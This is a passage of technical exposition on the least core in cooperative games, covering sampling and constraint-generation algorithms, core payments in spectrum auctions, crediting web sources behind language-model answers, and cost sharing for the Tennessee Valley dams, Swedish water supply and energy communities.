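Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, studied this approach for situations where nobody can choose which coalitions to observe. For example, a phone can record how much power it used while certain apps were running, but not how much it would have used with a different set of apps. They assumed the core is non-empty and looked for an allocation that satisfies the core constraint of every observed coalition. With enough observations, such an allocation probably also satisfies the constraints of nearly all the unobserved coalitions.

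Yan and Procaccia extended the result to the least core, so that it also covers games with an empty core. In their setting, the analyst can look up the value of any coalition and chooses the distribution from which to draw. They proved that a sample of order

(n + log(1/Δ))/δ²

is enough. With probability at least 1 − Δ, the resulting allocation leaves at most a fraction δ of coalitions with a shortfall above ε*, where the fraction refers to the same distribution as the sample. For 100 players, with δ and Δ both at 0.01, the formula gives about a million coalitions, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ coalitions in total.

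The sample can be this small because only about n numbers, the allocation and ε, determine which coalitions' constraints hold. That is too few to fit a large sample by accident, so if the constraints hold for every coalition in the sample, they probably hold for almost all the others. The guarantee can refer to ε*, which the analyst does not know, because leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum. The sampled program's minimum, ε̂, is therefore at most ε*, and any coalition that is at most ε̂ short is also at most ε* short.

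But ε̂ can be much too low. Suppose a sample for the three firms, which have 120 to share, includes every proper coalition except A and B together. The program then returns ε̂ = −15, which wrongly implies that every coalition could have a safety margin of 15, although ε* is 10. One of its solutions is (20, 15, 85). Five of the six proper coalitions have no shortfall, but A and B together get 35 when they could make 100. The theorem limits how many coalitions may be more than ε* short, but not how large their shortfalls may be.

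Yan and Procaccia's other bound has only the logarithm of n in it. It allows each coalition an additional shortfall of t and requires a sample of order

τ²(log n + log(1/Δ))/(t²δ²),

where τ is the largest value of any coalition divided by the smallest. This bound is useless for the three firms, since a single firm makes 0 and τ is undefined. It suits games such as those in which a coalition's value is the accuracy of a classifier, because a classifier that guesses among m classes is still right about 1/m of the time, which keeps τ at m or below. Even then, the logarithm helps only in very large games. With τ = 2, t = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, this bound is smaller than the other one only above about 5,000 players.

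No comparable result is possible for the nucleolus. Yan and Procaccia considered games with at least nine players and values between 0 and 1. They sought an allocation under which more than 99.5 per cent of coalitions have a shortfall within 0.02 of their shortfall at the nucleolus. Any deterministic method that finds such an allocation more than a fifth of the time in every such game needs a sample of order 2^(n/3), which for 100 players is about 10 billion coalitions.

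They also tested both results on three data sets with 10 to 14 features each, small enough to compare with the exact answer. The players were the features, and the value of a coalition was the accuracy of a classifier trained on only its features. The classifiers predicted the party of members of Congress from their votes, the presence of breast cancer from measurements of images, and the origin of wines from chemical analyses. Even when the sample was a small fraction of the coalitions, the allocation satisfied the least-core constraint for almost all coalitions. For the nucleolus, most coalitions still missed their target by more than 0.01, even with a much larger sample.

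Choosing one allocation from the least core creates a further difficulty. Harris and colleagues point out that Yan and Procaccia find ε̂ from the sample, then look for the minimum-norm allocation subject to the constraints of all coalitions. If there are too many constraints for the linear program, there are also too many for this step. Also, if ε̂ is below ε*, no allocation satisfies them all. The analyst therefore has to minimise the norm subject to only the sampled constraints.

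### The coalitions that a random sample misses

Whether it matters that a fraction δ of coalitions may be underpaid depends on which coalitions they are. A uniform draw includes each player with probability ½, so with 100 players, almost every coalition drawn has between 30 and 70 members. Only about 39 draws in a million produce a coalition of 30 or fewer. An allocation could therefore underpay every coalition of up to 30 players by a large amount and still satisfy the guarantee with δ = 0.0001, even though there are about 5 × 10²⁵ such coalitions.

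Small groups may be the most likely to leave, since ten people can agree on a plan more easily than fifty. A sample of larger coalitions gives some information about them, because a coalition can often make at least as much as a group inside it. But the larger coalition also receives the payments to its other members, so it may have no shortfall even when the small group does.

One remedy is to draw the size of the coalition first, with every size equally likely, and then draw a random coalition of that size. With 100 players, about 30 per cent of the sampled coalitions then have 30 or fewer members. This makes it much harder for an allocation to underpay small groups in general, but it can still easily underpay a particular one. There are about 17 trillion groups of ten among 100 players, so a sample will almost certainly miss any given group. An analyst who already suspects that certain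 groups could leave can add their constraints by hand.

Balkanski and colleagues proved that uniform sampling cannot ensure, even approximately, that no coalition is overcharged, even in games known to have a core. In a version of their example, 10,000 players in ten groups of 1,000 share a cost. Each player adds 1 to the cost, except that one special group never costs more than 600. A random coalition contains about 500 members of each group, and the chance that it contains more than 600 from the special group is less than one in a billion. The sample therefore does not reveal which group is special. The total cost is 9,600, so any allocation charges some group at least 960. If that is the special group, its members together pay at least 960, when they would pay only 600 on their own. In larger games of this kind, the charge can approach twice what the group would pay alone.

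If a game is small enough to keep every coalition's constraint, an analyst can sample objectives instead of coalitions. Camacho and colleagues repeatedly assign random weights to the players' payments and find the core allocation that maximises the weighted sum. Each solution is a corner of the core, and they use the corners they find to approximate its shape. For a game in which 11 museums share the income from a joint pass, solving 1,000 of these problems took about six seconds and recovered over 97 per cent of the core's volume, while a simple method of listing all the corners took about ten hours. But their tests stopped at 13 players, and the method requires a non-empty core.

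### Adjusting the payments step by step

Gemp and colleagues avoid solving a linear program altogether. In the simplest of their three methods, the analyst fixes a value of ε, starts from an equal split and goes through the coalitions one at a time. If a coalition's shortfall exceeds ε, its members each get an equal part of the excess. The payments now add up to too much, so the analyst takes the same amount from every player to restore the total. (If this would make a payment negative, that player gets 0 and the others give up more.)

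At (40, 40, 40), for example, A and B are 20 short. If ε is 10, that is 10 more than allowed, so A and B get 5 more each and the total rises to 130. Taking 3⅓ from every firm returns the total to 120 and gives (41.7, 41.7, 36.7). A and C now get 78.3 but need 80, and the same adjustment gives (41.9, 41.1, 36.9). B and C then need no adjustment. After 20 passes through the coalitions, the payments are about (49.8, 40.1, 30.1) and no pair is more than 10.1 short.

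The allocations that satisfy one coalition's constraint lie on one side of a flat boundary, and increasing each member's payment by the same amount moves the payments to the nearest point on that boundary. Restoring the total then moves them to the nearest non-negative payments with the right sum. If the ε-core contains an allocation with non-negative payments, repeating these steps converges to one. If ε is too low, the payments never settle, because no allocation satisfies all the constraints. The analyst can therefore approximate ε* by trying higher and lower values of ε.

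With 100 players, even one pass through all the coalitions is impossible, so Gemp and colleagues' second method draws a random batch of coalitions, averages the adjustments they require, and changes the payments by a fraction of that average. They proved that if the ε-core is non-empty, the expected excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the excess takes 16 times as many steps.

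Their third method, the Core Lagrangian, adjusts ε along with the payments. It gives each coalition S a penalty of d²/(2|S|), where d is the amount by which the shortfall of S exceeds ε, or 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to find the smallest ε at which the penalties of all coalitions add up to no more than a small limit γ². To do this, the method puts a price μ on the total penalty and considers the quantity

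ε + μ × (total penalty − γ²).

The process adjusts the payments and ε to lower this quantity, and adjusts μ to raise it. While no sampled coalition has a shortfall above ε, ε falls steadily. When some do, the payments to their members increase and ε falls more slowly or rises. If the total penalty stays above the limit, μ increases and the corrections become stronger. The process is meant to reach a saddle point, where no change in the payments or ε would lower the quantity and no change in μ would raise it.

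Each update takes a trial step, computes the update directions there from a new batch of coalitions, and then applies them from the original point. This helps keep the payments and the price from cycling. Gemp and colleagues proved that the distance from a saddle point, measured by how much either side could still improve the quantity, shrinks at a rate of 1/√T.

Like the entropic least core, this method works by repeated small adjustments, but without evaluating every coalition at each step. Payments cannot be negative and ε cannot fall below 0, so if the core is non-empty, the method can find a core allocation but not the one with the largest safety margin. It also draws coalitions at random, so a small coalition that is rarely drawn has almost no influence on the payments in a run of realistic length.

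### A test with 100 voters

Gemp and colleagues compared the Core Lagrangian with Yan and Procaccia's sampled program on 2,500 weighted voting games. Each game had 100 players with random weights from 1 to 100, and a quota between 10 and 90 per cent of the expected total weight. They solved the sampled program with 500 to 16,000 coalitions and gave the Core Lagrangian the same amount of time. They then measured the largest shortfall each allocation left among 50,000 randomly drawn coalitions.

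On average, the Core Lagrangian left a clearly smaller shortfall than the sampled program, though the sampled program sometimes did better when the quota was close to half of the expected weight. The timings also depend on the software, since the sampled program ran in a general-purpose optimisation package and the Core Lagrangian ran in a library designed for fast numerical computing.

The check can miss the coalitions with the largest shortfalls. Suppose that the quota is a tenth of the expected weight, or 505 votes, and that every player gets 1/100 of the prize. The six heaviest players can typically win together but get only 0.06 of the prize, a shortfall of 0.94. The smallest of 50,000 uniformly drawn coalitions would have about 30 members, so the largest shortfall in the check would be about 0.7. At a quota of 90 per cent, practically none of the random coalitions can win, so almost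 any allocation passes. The check is most informative when the quota is near half, because many random coalitions then win by a narrow margin. The same is true of the coalitions in the sampled program, which may be why the program was more competitive near that quota.

The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the Core Lagrangian usually did better on random coalitions for a given amount of computing time, not that it comes closer to ε*.

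### Constraint generation

Only a few coalitions are needed to determine ε*. By a standard result about linear programs, the dual program always has an optimal solution with positive weights on at most n coalitions. With 100 players, the right 100 constraints would therefore give the same ε* as the full program. In constraint generation, the analyst looks for these constraints by first solving the program with only a few. The analyst then searches for a coalition whose shortfall at the solution exceeds the program's ε, adds its constraint, solves the program again, and repeats until no such coalition exists.

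For the three firms, one can start with only the constraints on single firms.

| Round | Constraints | ε | Payments | Most underpaid coalition | Its shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | −40 | 40, 40, 40 | AB | 20 |
| 2 | A, B, C, AB | −10 | 55, 55, 10 | AC | 25 |
| 3 | A, B, C, AB, AC | −10 | 90, 20, 10 | BC | 50 |
| 4 | All six | 10 | 50, 40, 30 | None above 10 | – |

In rounds 2 and 3, the program has several optimal solutions, and the table shows one of them. With only three players, the method ends up using every constraint, but in larger games it can stop long before that.

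Each round also narrows the range in which ε* can lie. The program's ε is at most ε*, because the program leaves out some constraints, and the largest shortfall at any allocation is at least ε*. After round 2, the equal split is still the best allocation found, so ε* is between −10 and 20. An analyst who needs only a rough answer can stop when the range is narrow enough.

The upper end of this range is reliable only if the search finds the most underpaid coalition, which again requires solving the separation problem. Constraint generation also has no general polynomial limit on the number of rounds, unlike the ellipsoid method.

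If an exact search is too slow, the analyst can draw random batches of coalitions and stop when a batch contains no underpaid coalition. Harris and colleagues proved that with at most T rounds and at least log(T/γ)/δ coalitions per batch, the probability is at least 1 − γ that no more than a fraction δ of all coalitions are underpaid by more than ε*. Like the guarantee for the sampled program, this one can miss underpaid small groups.

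Harris and colleagues calculate, however, that the total number of draws grows roughly as n²/δ for random search combined with the ellipsoid method, and as n/δ² for the sampled program. Ignoring constants and logarithms, random search needs fewer draws when δ is below 1/n. With 32 players and δ = 0.01, the figures are about 100,000 for random search and 320,000 for the sampled program.

### Core payments in auctions

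Governments use constraint generation to set prices in auctions of radio spectrum. In a combinatorial auction, companies bid on packages of licences, and the auctioneer accepts the combination of bids with the highest total. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule charges each winner the amount by which its presence reduces the value the other bidders obtain. Under this rule, no bidder can gain by misstating what a package is worth to it, but the prices can be very low.

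Suppose one company bids 2 for two licences together, and two others bid 2 for one licence each. The two smaller bidders win. If either of them had stayed away, the remaining bidders could still have obtained a value of 2, which is what the other winner obtains now, so both winners pay nothing. The losing company was willing to pay 2, so it and the seller could do better as a coalition, and the outcome is not in the core. It would be in the core if the winners paid 1 each.

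Day and Raghavan described a method for finding core payments in a 2005 working paper and published it in 2007 as *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*. The method starts from the VCG prices and searches for the coalition of bidders that could offer the seller the most. A winner will join a coalition only if it keeps its current profit, so the search subtracts that profit from each winner's bids and solves the winner-selection problem again. If the best offer exceeds what the seller is getting, the winners outside the coalition must pay enough to match it. The method adds this constraint, finds the lowest total payment that satisfies all the constraints so far, and searches again.

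In Day and Raghavan's example, eight bidders compete, and bidders 1, 2 and 3 win with VCG prices of 10 each. Bidders 3 and 4 could offer the seller 38 instead of 30, so winners 1 and 2 must pay at least 28 between them, and the prices become 14, 14 and 10. Bidders 2 and 5 could then offer 40 instead of 38, so winners 1 and 3 must pay at least 26 between them. The prices become 16, 12 and 10, and no coalition can offer more than their total of 38. The method needed the constraints of only two of the 255 coalitions that eight bidders can form.

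The search is NP-hard, but it is the same problem the auctioneer must solve anyway to choose the winners, so the auctioneer already has software for it. These auctions don't need a positive ε because the core always contains at least the outcome in which every winner pays its full bid. The auctioneer must still decide which core payments to choose.

Day and Raghavan minimize the total payment because a bidder that misstates its values can gain at most the difference between its payment and its VCG price. Day and Cramton (2012), in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, report that European spectrum auctions have used a quadratic rule, which chooses the core payments with the smallest sum of squared differences from a reference point such as the VCG prices. According to *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, this is the most common rule in practice, although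 no rule that always selects core payments can remove every incentive to misstate values. A computer search over 366 rules found some that did better than the quadratic rule on efficiency, incentives and revenue.

### Paying the sources behind an AI answer

Harris and colleagues (May 2026) applied constraint generation to the problem of the 32 web pages. A company that earns money when its language model answers a question could share some of that money with the owners of the pages in the model's context window, the text the model is given when it answers. The pages are the players. A coalition has value 1 if the model can answer correctly from its pages alone, and 0 otherwise. Finding one value takes two calls to a language model, one to answer the question and one to grade the answer.

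If adding pages never turns a right answer into a wrong one, only the minimal winning coalitions matter. These are sets of pages that produce the right answer but would not if any page were removed. Every other winning coalition contains a minimal one, and since payments are not negative, it gets at least as much. Suppose page 1 answers the question alone, pages 2 and 3 answer it together, and the other 29 pages are irrelevant. Two constraints then replace more than four billion. Page 1 gets ½ and pages 2 and 3 share the other ½, so ε* is ½. The minimum-norm rule gives ¼ to each of pages 2 and 3.

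An analyst who has a complete list of the minimal winning coalitions can solve the program in time polynomial in the number of pages and the length of the list. If the list is incomplete but the analyst has an exact method for finding the winning coalition that receives the least, each search either finds a missing coalition or proves that no more are needed.

Harris and colleagues had no exact search, so they tried two substitutes. One draws random batches of 64 coalitions. The other shows a language model the current payments and asks which sets of pages are likely to be underpaid. The algorithm checks each proposal by having a model answer from those pages, and adds a constraint only if the set is underpaid. A bad proposal therefore wastes model calls but does not distort the payments. However, the model may fail to propose an underpaid set, and the algorithm then stops too early. They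 also tried asking the language model at the outset for sets of pages likely to be minimal winning coalitions.

Harris and colleagues tested these methods on two collections of questions. BrowseComp-Plus, an existing benchmark, labels documents as gold (enough to answer the question alone), evidence (useful in combination) or negative (irrelevant or distracting). Only 64 per cent of its gold documents led to a correct answer when the model used them alone, so the researchers had a language model write a second collection in which every gold document was sufficient. Each collection supplied 32 test cases.

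To compare the methods, they measured shortfalls in 4,096 random coalitions and took the 99th percentile. They didn't use the maximum because a single mistake, such as an answer the model could give without the documents, could determine it.

The baseline, Yan and Procaccia's method with 4,096 sampled coalitions, required 8,192 calls. Constraint generation with random search had equal or smaller shortfalls with 3 to 17 times fewer calls. On BrowseComp-Plus with 32 documents, both methods had a shortfall of about 0.64, and random search needed a median of about 2,200 calls. On the new collection, the shortfalls were 0.47 for random search and 0.48 for the baseline.

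Searching with the language model was much faster still, with medians of 64 to 145 calls, but the shortfalls were generally higher, at 0.51 to 0.80. It also missed many useful sources, giving no value to up to 47 per cent of gold documents, compared with 3.6 per cent under the baseline. But it gave value to at most 2 per cent of the negative documents, compared with 72 per cent under the baseline. A large random coalition often contains negative documents alongside a gold one, and the program can satisfy its constraint by giving value to any of them. The language model proposes sets of documents that look useful, so giving value to the rest does not help satisfy the constraints.

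The minimum-norm rule roughly doubled the share of documents that received credit, so fewer gold documents got none but more negative documents got some.

In games with 10 documents, Harris and colleagues could check all 1,022 proper coalitions. When the language model supplied both the initial coalitions and the later proposals, the largest shortfall was within 0.01 of the best possible in more than 90 per cent of cases after fewer than 100 calls. This is stronger evidence than the results for 32 documents, where they checked random coalitions of about 16 members each. Checking coalitions of that size is a poor test of whether a single gold document gets enough.

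Asking the language model for the payments in a single call, with no checking, also worked fairly well. The average shortfall was within about 20 per cent of the baseline's on BrowseComp-Plus and within about 10 per cent on the new collection, though in some cases the shortfall was 0.23 higher. Harris and colleagues think this method may be good enough when little is at stake. In most other settings, they recommend using the language model's proposals within constraint generation. Random search needs many more calls, but these may be justified where missing a source would deprive its owner of income.

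### Errors in the values

All these methods take the values v(S) as given, but a grader can misjudge an answer and a company can misjudge what its partners would earn without it. Harris and colleagues proved a limit on how much such errors can change the least-core value. Let v̂ be the estimated values, with v̂(N) = v(N), and let ε̂ now be the exact least-core value of the estimated game. Then

|ε* − ε̂| ≤ max Σ λ_S |v(S) − v̂(S)|,

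where the maximum is over all weights that add up to 1 and cover every player equally.

The proof uses the dual program. Its constraints don't involve the coalition values, so the optimal weights for the true game are also allowed in the estimated game. These weights give a lower bound on ε̂ that differs from ε* by at most the weighted sum of the errors. Swapping the two games gives the bound in the other direction.

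If no estimated value is off by more than r, then ε̂ is within r of ε*. An allocation in the least core of the estimated game then leaves no coalition more than ε* + 2r short in the true game, because the estimate of v(S) and ε̂ can each be off by r.

When only one value is wrong, ε* changes by at most half the error. No proper coalition S can have a weight above ½, because the other coalitions must together give each player outside S at least as much weight as S gives its members. If an analyst records the value of A and B as 112 instead of 100, ε* can change by at most 6, and it actually rises by 4, from 10 to 14. The payments become (54, 44, 22), so A and B together receive 2 less than their true value, while each of the other two pairs receives 14 less than its own.

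Half of an error can still be large when values are 0 or 1. Suppose only page 1 contains the answer to a question, so it should get the whole payment and ε* is 0. If the model once answers correctly from memory when it has only page 2, each page appears to be sufficient alone. The estimated least-core value is then ½, and page 2 gets half the payment because of one grading mistake.

Even when many values are wrong, they can belong to a tiny fraction of the coalitions. Harris and colleagues give an example which, in corrected form, divides the players into two equal halves. In the true game, a coalition wins only if it contains the whole first half. In the estimated game, it wins if it contains either whole half. The true ε* is 0, because the first half can be given the entire prize. In the estimated game, the two halves can win separately, so ε̂ is ½ and each half gets half of the prize.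 With 100 players, the estimates are wrong for only about one coalition in 10¹⁵, so an analyst who checked a random sample of the values would almost certainly find no errors.

It is more useful to check the coalitions with positive weight in an optimal solution of the estimated dual program. The analyst can always choose a solution with at most n such coalitions. If their estimated values are right, the true ε* is at least as high as the estimate, by the same argument as in the proof. In the example, these coalitions can be the two halves, and checking the second half would reveal the mistake. This check can miss a coalition whose value the analyst has underestimated, since that coalition may have no weight in the estimated dual solution.

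Convex games require fewer accurate estimates. As in the exact case, the players can join in a fixed order, and each receives the estimated value they add. Harris and colleagues proved that if the true game is convex, no coalition is then short by more than twice the sum of the errors in the values of the groups formed along the way. For 100 players, this requires accurate estimates for only 99 coalitions besides the grand coalition, and errors in all the others have no effect. The resulting allocation is close to the core but may be far from the one with the largest safety margin.

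## Sharing the costs and gains of joint projects

When towns build a reservoir together, they can usually estimate its cost reasonably well but can only guess what it will be worth to them. The least core still applies, because an analyst can treat the money saved by building together as the value to be shared.

### From costs to savings

Let c(S) be the lowest cost at which coalition S could serve its own members, and c(i) the cost for player i alone. The value of S is what its members save by cooperating:

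v(S) = Σ_{i∈S} c(i) − c(S).

A player that receives x_i of the savings pays y_i = c(i) − x_i. Substituting this into the shortfall gives

v(S) − x(S) = y(S) − c(S),

which is the amount by which S overpays compared with its own cheapest alternative. The least core is therefore the same whether the analyst starts from costs or from savings.

*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) gives an example with three towns. A, B and C could each supply themselves with water for $6.5 million, $4.2 million and $1.5 million a year. A and B together would pay $10.3 million, B and C $5.3 million, and all three $10.6 million. A and C lie on opposite sides of B and save nothing by cooperating without it. Together the three towns save $1.6 million, which the least core divides equally, so A pays about $5.97 million, B $3.67 million and C $0.97 million.

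The proportional version of the least core does depend on whether it is applied to costs or savings. Applied to savings, it gives B the whole $1.6 million, because neither A nor C can save anything without B. Applied to costs, it makes every coalition's bill at least 10 per cent lower than what the coalition would pay on its own, and B saves only about $0.79 million.

When costs are shared, the core also ensures that no coalition subsidises the others, a test that makes sense even when nobody is free to leave. The total bill is fixed, so if no coalition pays more than it would on its own, every coalition pays at least the extra cost of including it. For example, adding B to A and C raises the cost from $8 million to $10.6 million, so if B paid less than $2.6 million, A and C would be subsidising it.

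### The Tennessee Valley dams

The law that created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 required it to divide the cost of its first dams among the purposes they served. *Tennessee Valley Authority Program* lists these as flood control, navigation, fertilizer, national defence and hydroelectric power. The same provision, which appears in the US Code as *Allocation and charge of value and cost of plants to particular objects*, also covers the sale of surplus power at a profit. Whether a price is profitable depends on how much of the dams' cost is charged to power.

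Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, treats the three main purposes of the TVA system as players, using figures from J. S. Ransmeier's 1942 study. A system for navigation alone would have cost $163.5 million, one for flood control $140.8 million, and one for power $250.1 million. Navigation and flood control together would have cost $301.6 million, navigation and power $378.8 million, and flood control and power $367.4 million. A system for all three cost $412.6 million.

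Ransmeier wanted a rule that charged no purpose or group of purposes more than a separate system for it would cost. This is the core condition, which Ransmeier described eleven years before Gillies's thesis.

*Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (Tijs and Driessen, 1986) gives formulas for two of the rules that the TVA's engineers and economists considered in the 1930s. Both start by charging each purpose its separable cost, the extra cost of adding it to the other two. For navigation this is 412.6 − 367.4 = $45.2 million. The three separable costs add up to $190 million, which leaves $222.6 million of the total. The equal charge method divides this equally among the three purposes. The alternative cost avoided method, which the economist Martin Glaeser proposed, divides it in proportion to the gap between each purpose's stand-alone cost and its separable cost.

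| Charge in millions of dollars | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate system | 163.5 | 140.8 | 250.1 |
| Equal charge | 119.4 | 108.0 | 185.2 |
| Alternative cost avoided | 117.5 | 99.2 | 196.0 |
| Shapley value | 117.8 | 100.8 | 194.0 |
| Least core | 116.2 | 93.5 | 202.8 |

All four divisions are in the core. In the least core, each purpose saves $47.3 million compared with a separate system. Pairs of purposes do not affect the result, because no pair could save more than $34.8 million without the third.

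The charge to navigation varies by only about $3 million between the rules. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) similarly states that a large change in how the TVA divided the common costs of the first three dams would have had a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total.

The rules differ more when cooperation saves less. Young also considers a total cost of $515 million, with the other costs unchanged. The equal charge method would charge flood control $142.1 million, which is $1.3 million more than a separate system would cost. The Shapley value would charge navigation and power together $1.3 million more than a system for those two alone. The alternative cost avoided method stays in the core. With three players, it always does when a core exists, because it charges each purpose an amount between its separable and stand-alone costs, and a three-player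 core has no other constraints. With four or more players, it can fall outside the core because it ignores coalitions of intermediate size.

Glaeser's method divides the savings in proportion to what each player adds to the total savings, as Straffin and Heaney observed in *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority* (1981). Gately proposed the same division for general games in 1974, to limit each player's "propensity to disrupt" an agreement. Under this division of the TVA's savings, dropping any one purpose would cost the other two about 1.57 times what it would cost that purpose. The division is the equal-ratio solution that Williams later found to fit market data well. For the TVA's figures, it also equals the τ-value, which Tijs introduced in 1981 as a compromise between the least and the most that each player could reasonably be asked to pay.

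The TVA maintained that it relied on judgment and not on any single formula, which Ransmeier compared to a "trance method" of valuation. According to Young, however, the agency used a variant of Glaeser's method and rounded the results. Its accounts for June 1945, which covered 16 dams, show how this worked. TVA staff designed three imaginary systems, each meant to serve one purpose as well as the real dams did, and estimated their costs at $225.5 million for navigation, $227.7 million for flood control and $374.9 million for power. From each figure they subtracted what the TVA had spent specifically on that purpose. The remainders were 30.2, 29.5 and 40.3 per cent of their total, and the TVA divided the $345.6 million of joint costs into shares of 30, 30 and 40 per cent.

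This rule was therefore used to divide real costs. A refined version, the separable costs–remaining benefits method, replaces a purpose's stand-alone cost with its expected benefit if the benefit is smaller. It became the standard textbook method for multipurpose reservoirs, and agencies in the United States and Japan adopted it. Game theorists applied the core and the nucleolus to the TVA's problem only decades later.

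### Water for southern Sweden

The players in the Swedish case were municipalities, which could decide whether to take part. Skåne, the region around Malmö, had 18 municipalities, which got most of their water from two lakes and local groundwater. Several had formed the Sydvatten Company, which planned an 80-kilometre tunnel to a lake outside the region. The tunnel could not supply water before the late 1980s, so Young and colleagues asked how the municipalities could have shared the cost of other ways to meet the extra demand forecast for 1970–1980.

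Eighteen municipalities can form 262,143 coalitions, far too many to cost one by one. Young and colleagues combined the municipalities into six groups based on geography and existing pipelines, which left 63 coalitions. For each one they estimated the cheapest combination of pipes, pumps and treatment works, spreading capital costs over 20 years at 6 per cent interest. Cooperation saves money partly because large works are cheaper per unit of water. By their formula for one of the lakes, doubling a plant's output raises its capital cost by only 67 per cent.

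The study left out the cost of distributing water within each municipality because it was assumed to be the same under any arrangement. Including a municipality's distribution cost would have raised its charge by the same amount under the least core as under the Shapley value, and would not have changed the other municipalities' charges.

The six groups would pay 108.61 million kronor separately and 83.82 million together. Each group in the table is named after one of its municipalities, and the charges are in millions of kronor.

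| | Ängelholm | Helsingborg | Kävlinge | Lund | Malmö | Trelleborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate supply | 21.95 | 17.08 | 10.91 | 15.88 | 20.81 | 21.98 |
| By population | 10.13 | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 |
| Shapley value | 20.01 | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 |
| Nucleolus | 20.35 | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 |
| Per-member nucleolus | 20.03 | 12.52 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 18.54 | 19.71 |
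| Proportional nucleolus | 20.36 | 12.46 | 3.52 | 8.67 | 18.82 | 19.99 |

Three coalitions determine the least core. Ängelholm alone, Malmö with Trelleborg, and Helsingborg with Kävlinge and Lund could run three separate systems for a total of 88.62. The joint system costs 4.80 less, so at least one of these coalitions saves no more than 1.60. The nucleolus gives every coalition a saving of at least 1.60, apart from rounding, so ε* is −1.60. In every least-core allocation, Ängelholm pays 20.35, Malmö and Trelleborg together pay 37.81, and Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund together pay 25.66. Malmö's own charge can range from 17.43 to 19.21, and in the nucleolus it is the midpoint.

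Under the per-member version, every coalition pays at least 0.53 less per group than it would for its own system. Under the proportional version, every coalition saves at least 15 per cent more than it could if its members cooperated only with each other.

The Shapley value charges Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund 0.43 more than a system of their own would cost, and the separable costs–remaining benefits method charges them 2.54 more. The second method uses the extra cost of adding Malmö or Trelleborg individually, but adding both costs much more than the sum of those two figures.

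Young and colleagues then supposed that the joint system cost 4 million more than planned, bringing the total to 87.82 million. Under the nucleolus, Kävlinge's charge would fall from 5.00 to 4.51 million, while Helsingborg and Lund would each pay 1.19 million more. The Shapley value and the per-member nucleolus would add about 0.67 million to every group's charge. The proportional nucleolus would divide the overrun in proportion to each group's savings, adding 1.20 million to Kävlinge's charge and 0.25 million to Ängelholm's.

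An overrun of this size would also leave the core empty. To avoid being subsidised by the rest, Ängelholm would have to pay at least 21.36, Helsingborg 13.85 and Lund 10.40. These add up to 45.61, but the three groups could together supply themselves for 43.22. The least-core value would be about 0.60. The core would become empty once the overrun passed about 3.2 million. By then the groups might have no alternative, since they would have given up their separate plans when they joined. Young and colleagues therefore argue that participants should agree in advance on how to divide any overrun.

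They thought that the proportional nucleolus deserved serious consideration. The per-member version can give money to a participant who contributes no savings. Three years later, Young favoured the ordinary nucleolus for one-off decisions where a core allocation is important, partly because the remaining players' allocation is still the nucleolus after others leave with their payments.

The municipalities chose a simpler rule, based on population. This rule would charge Malmö 34.22 under the study's figures, although Malmö could supply itself for 20.81. The figures describe a hypothetical system, so they do not show that Malmö actually overpaid. The choice did not surprise Young and colleagues, because the more sophisticated rules depend on cost and demand estimates that may be unreliable, whereas population figures are hard to dispute. But by the time of their study, rising costs and slower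 growth in demand had brought the rule into question.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, where Young worked, also published a summary of the study for officials. The institute argued that decision makers needed at least a basic understanding of such methods. In 1985 Young still described theory as "far in advance of actual practice", and according to the book he edited, the theory had had little influence on company accounting. Spectrum auctions, which came later, are a clearer case of governments using core payments.

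### Energy communities

Households and firms can share electricity through an aggregator, as in the communities that Bigi and colleagues model. The gain they divide can include a government reward for the energy they share. The analyst finds a coalition's gain by solving an optimisation program that sets how much each member produces, uses and exchanges.

No coalition without the aggregator has any value, which leads to a simple formula for the least core. Let m = −ε* be the largest possible safety margin. Take any coalition S that includes the aggregator and leaves out k users. Each of those users makes nothing alone and must get at least m, while S must get at least v(S) + m. The total must therefore be at least v(S) + (k + 1)m. If this holds for every such S, paying each user exactly m and the aggregator the rest gives every proper coalition the required margin. When the core is non-empty,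 it follows that

m = min (v(N) − v(S))/(k + 1),

where the minimum is over all proper coalitions that include the aggregator.

In the earlier example, with producers of 10 and 90 units and consumers of 86 and 14, all four members together make 100. Without the smaller producer they make 90, which limits the margin to (100 − 90)/2 = 5. Without the smaller producer and the smaller consumer they make 86, which gives a stricter limit of (100 − 86)/3 = 14/3.

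An analyst who knows only the values of the coalitions that leave out one user can still bound m. If admission is free, m is at least the smallest loss from leaving out one user, divided by the number of users. It is at most half that loss, and at most an equal share of v(N). In the example, these bounds put m between 2 and 5.

The least core only narrows the aggregator's share to between 5⅓ and 81⅓. The smaller producer and the smaller consumer always get 14/3 each, because the coalition that determines the margin excludes them. The aggregator gets the most, 81⅓, when the two larger users also get only 14/3 each. The aggregator and the two smaller users could make 10 by themselves, so with the margin they must get at least 14⅔ together. Subtracting the smaller users' shares leaves the aggregator at least 5⅓. Bigi and colleagues give an exact formula for the maximum in any community with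 a non-empty core, but only lower bounds for the minimum.

Admission fees can leave the core empty, because a user may add less to the community than it costs to admit them. Suppose two producers can supply 6 and 4 units, one consumer can use 6, and admitting the smaller producer costs 2. The larger producer can meet all the demand alone, so the community makes 6 without the smaller producer and 4 with both. In general, the core is non-empty exactly when no coalition that includes the aggregator makes more than the whole community.

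The least-core value ε* in this example is 1. The smaller producer would have to pay 1 on top of the fee, and the others would share 5, still 1 less than they could make without that producer. Whenever fees leave the core empty, ε* is at least half the amount by which the best smaller coalition outperforms the whole community, but less than the full amount. In such cases, the simple formula for m usually fails. If the community can refuse a member, it may be more sensible to leave that member out than to compensate everyone else for the loss.

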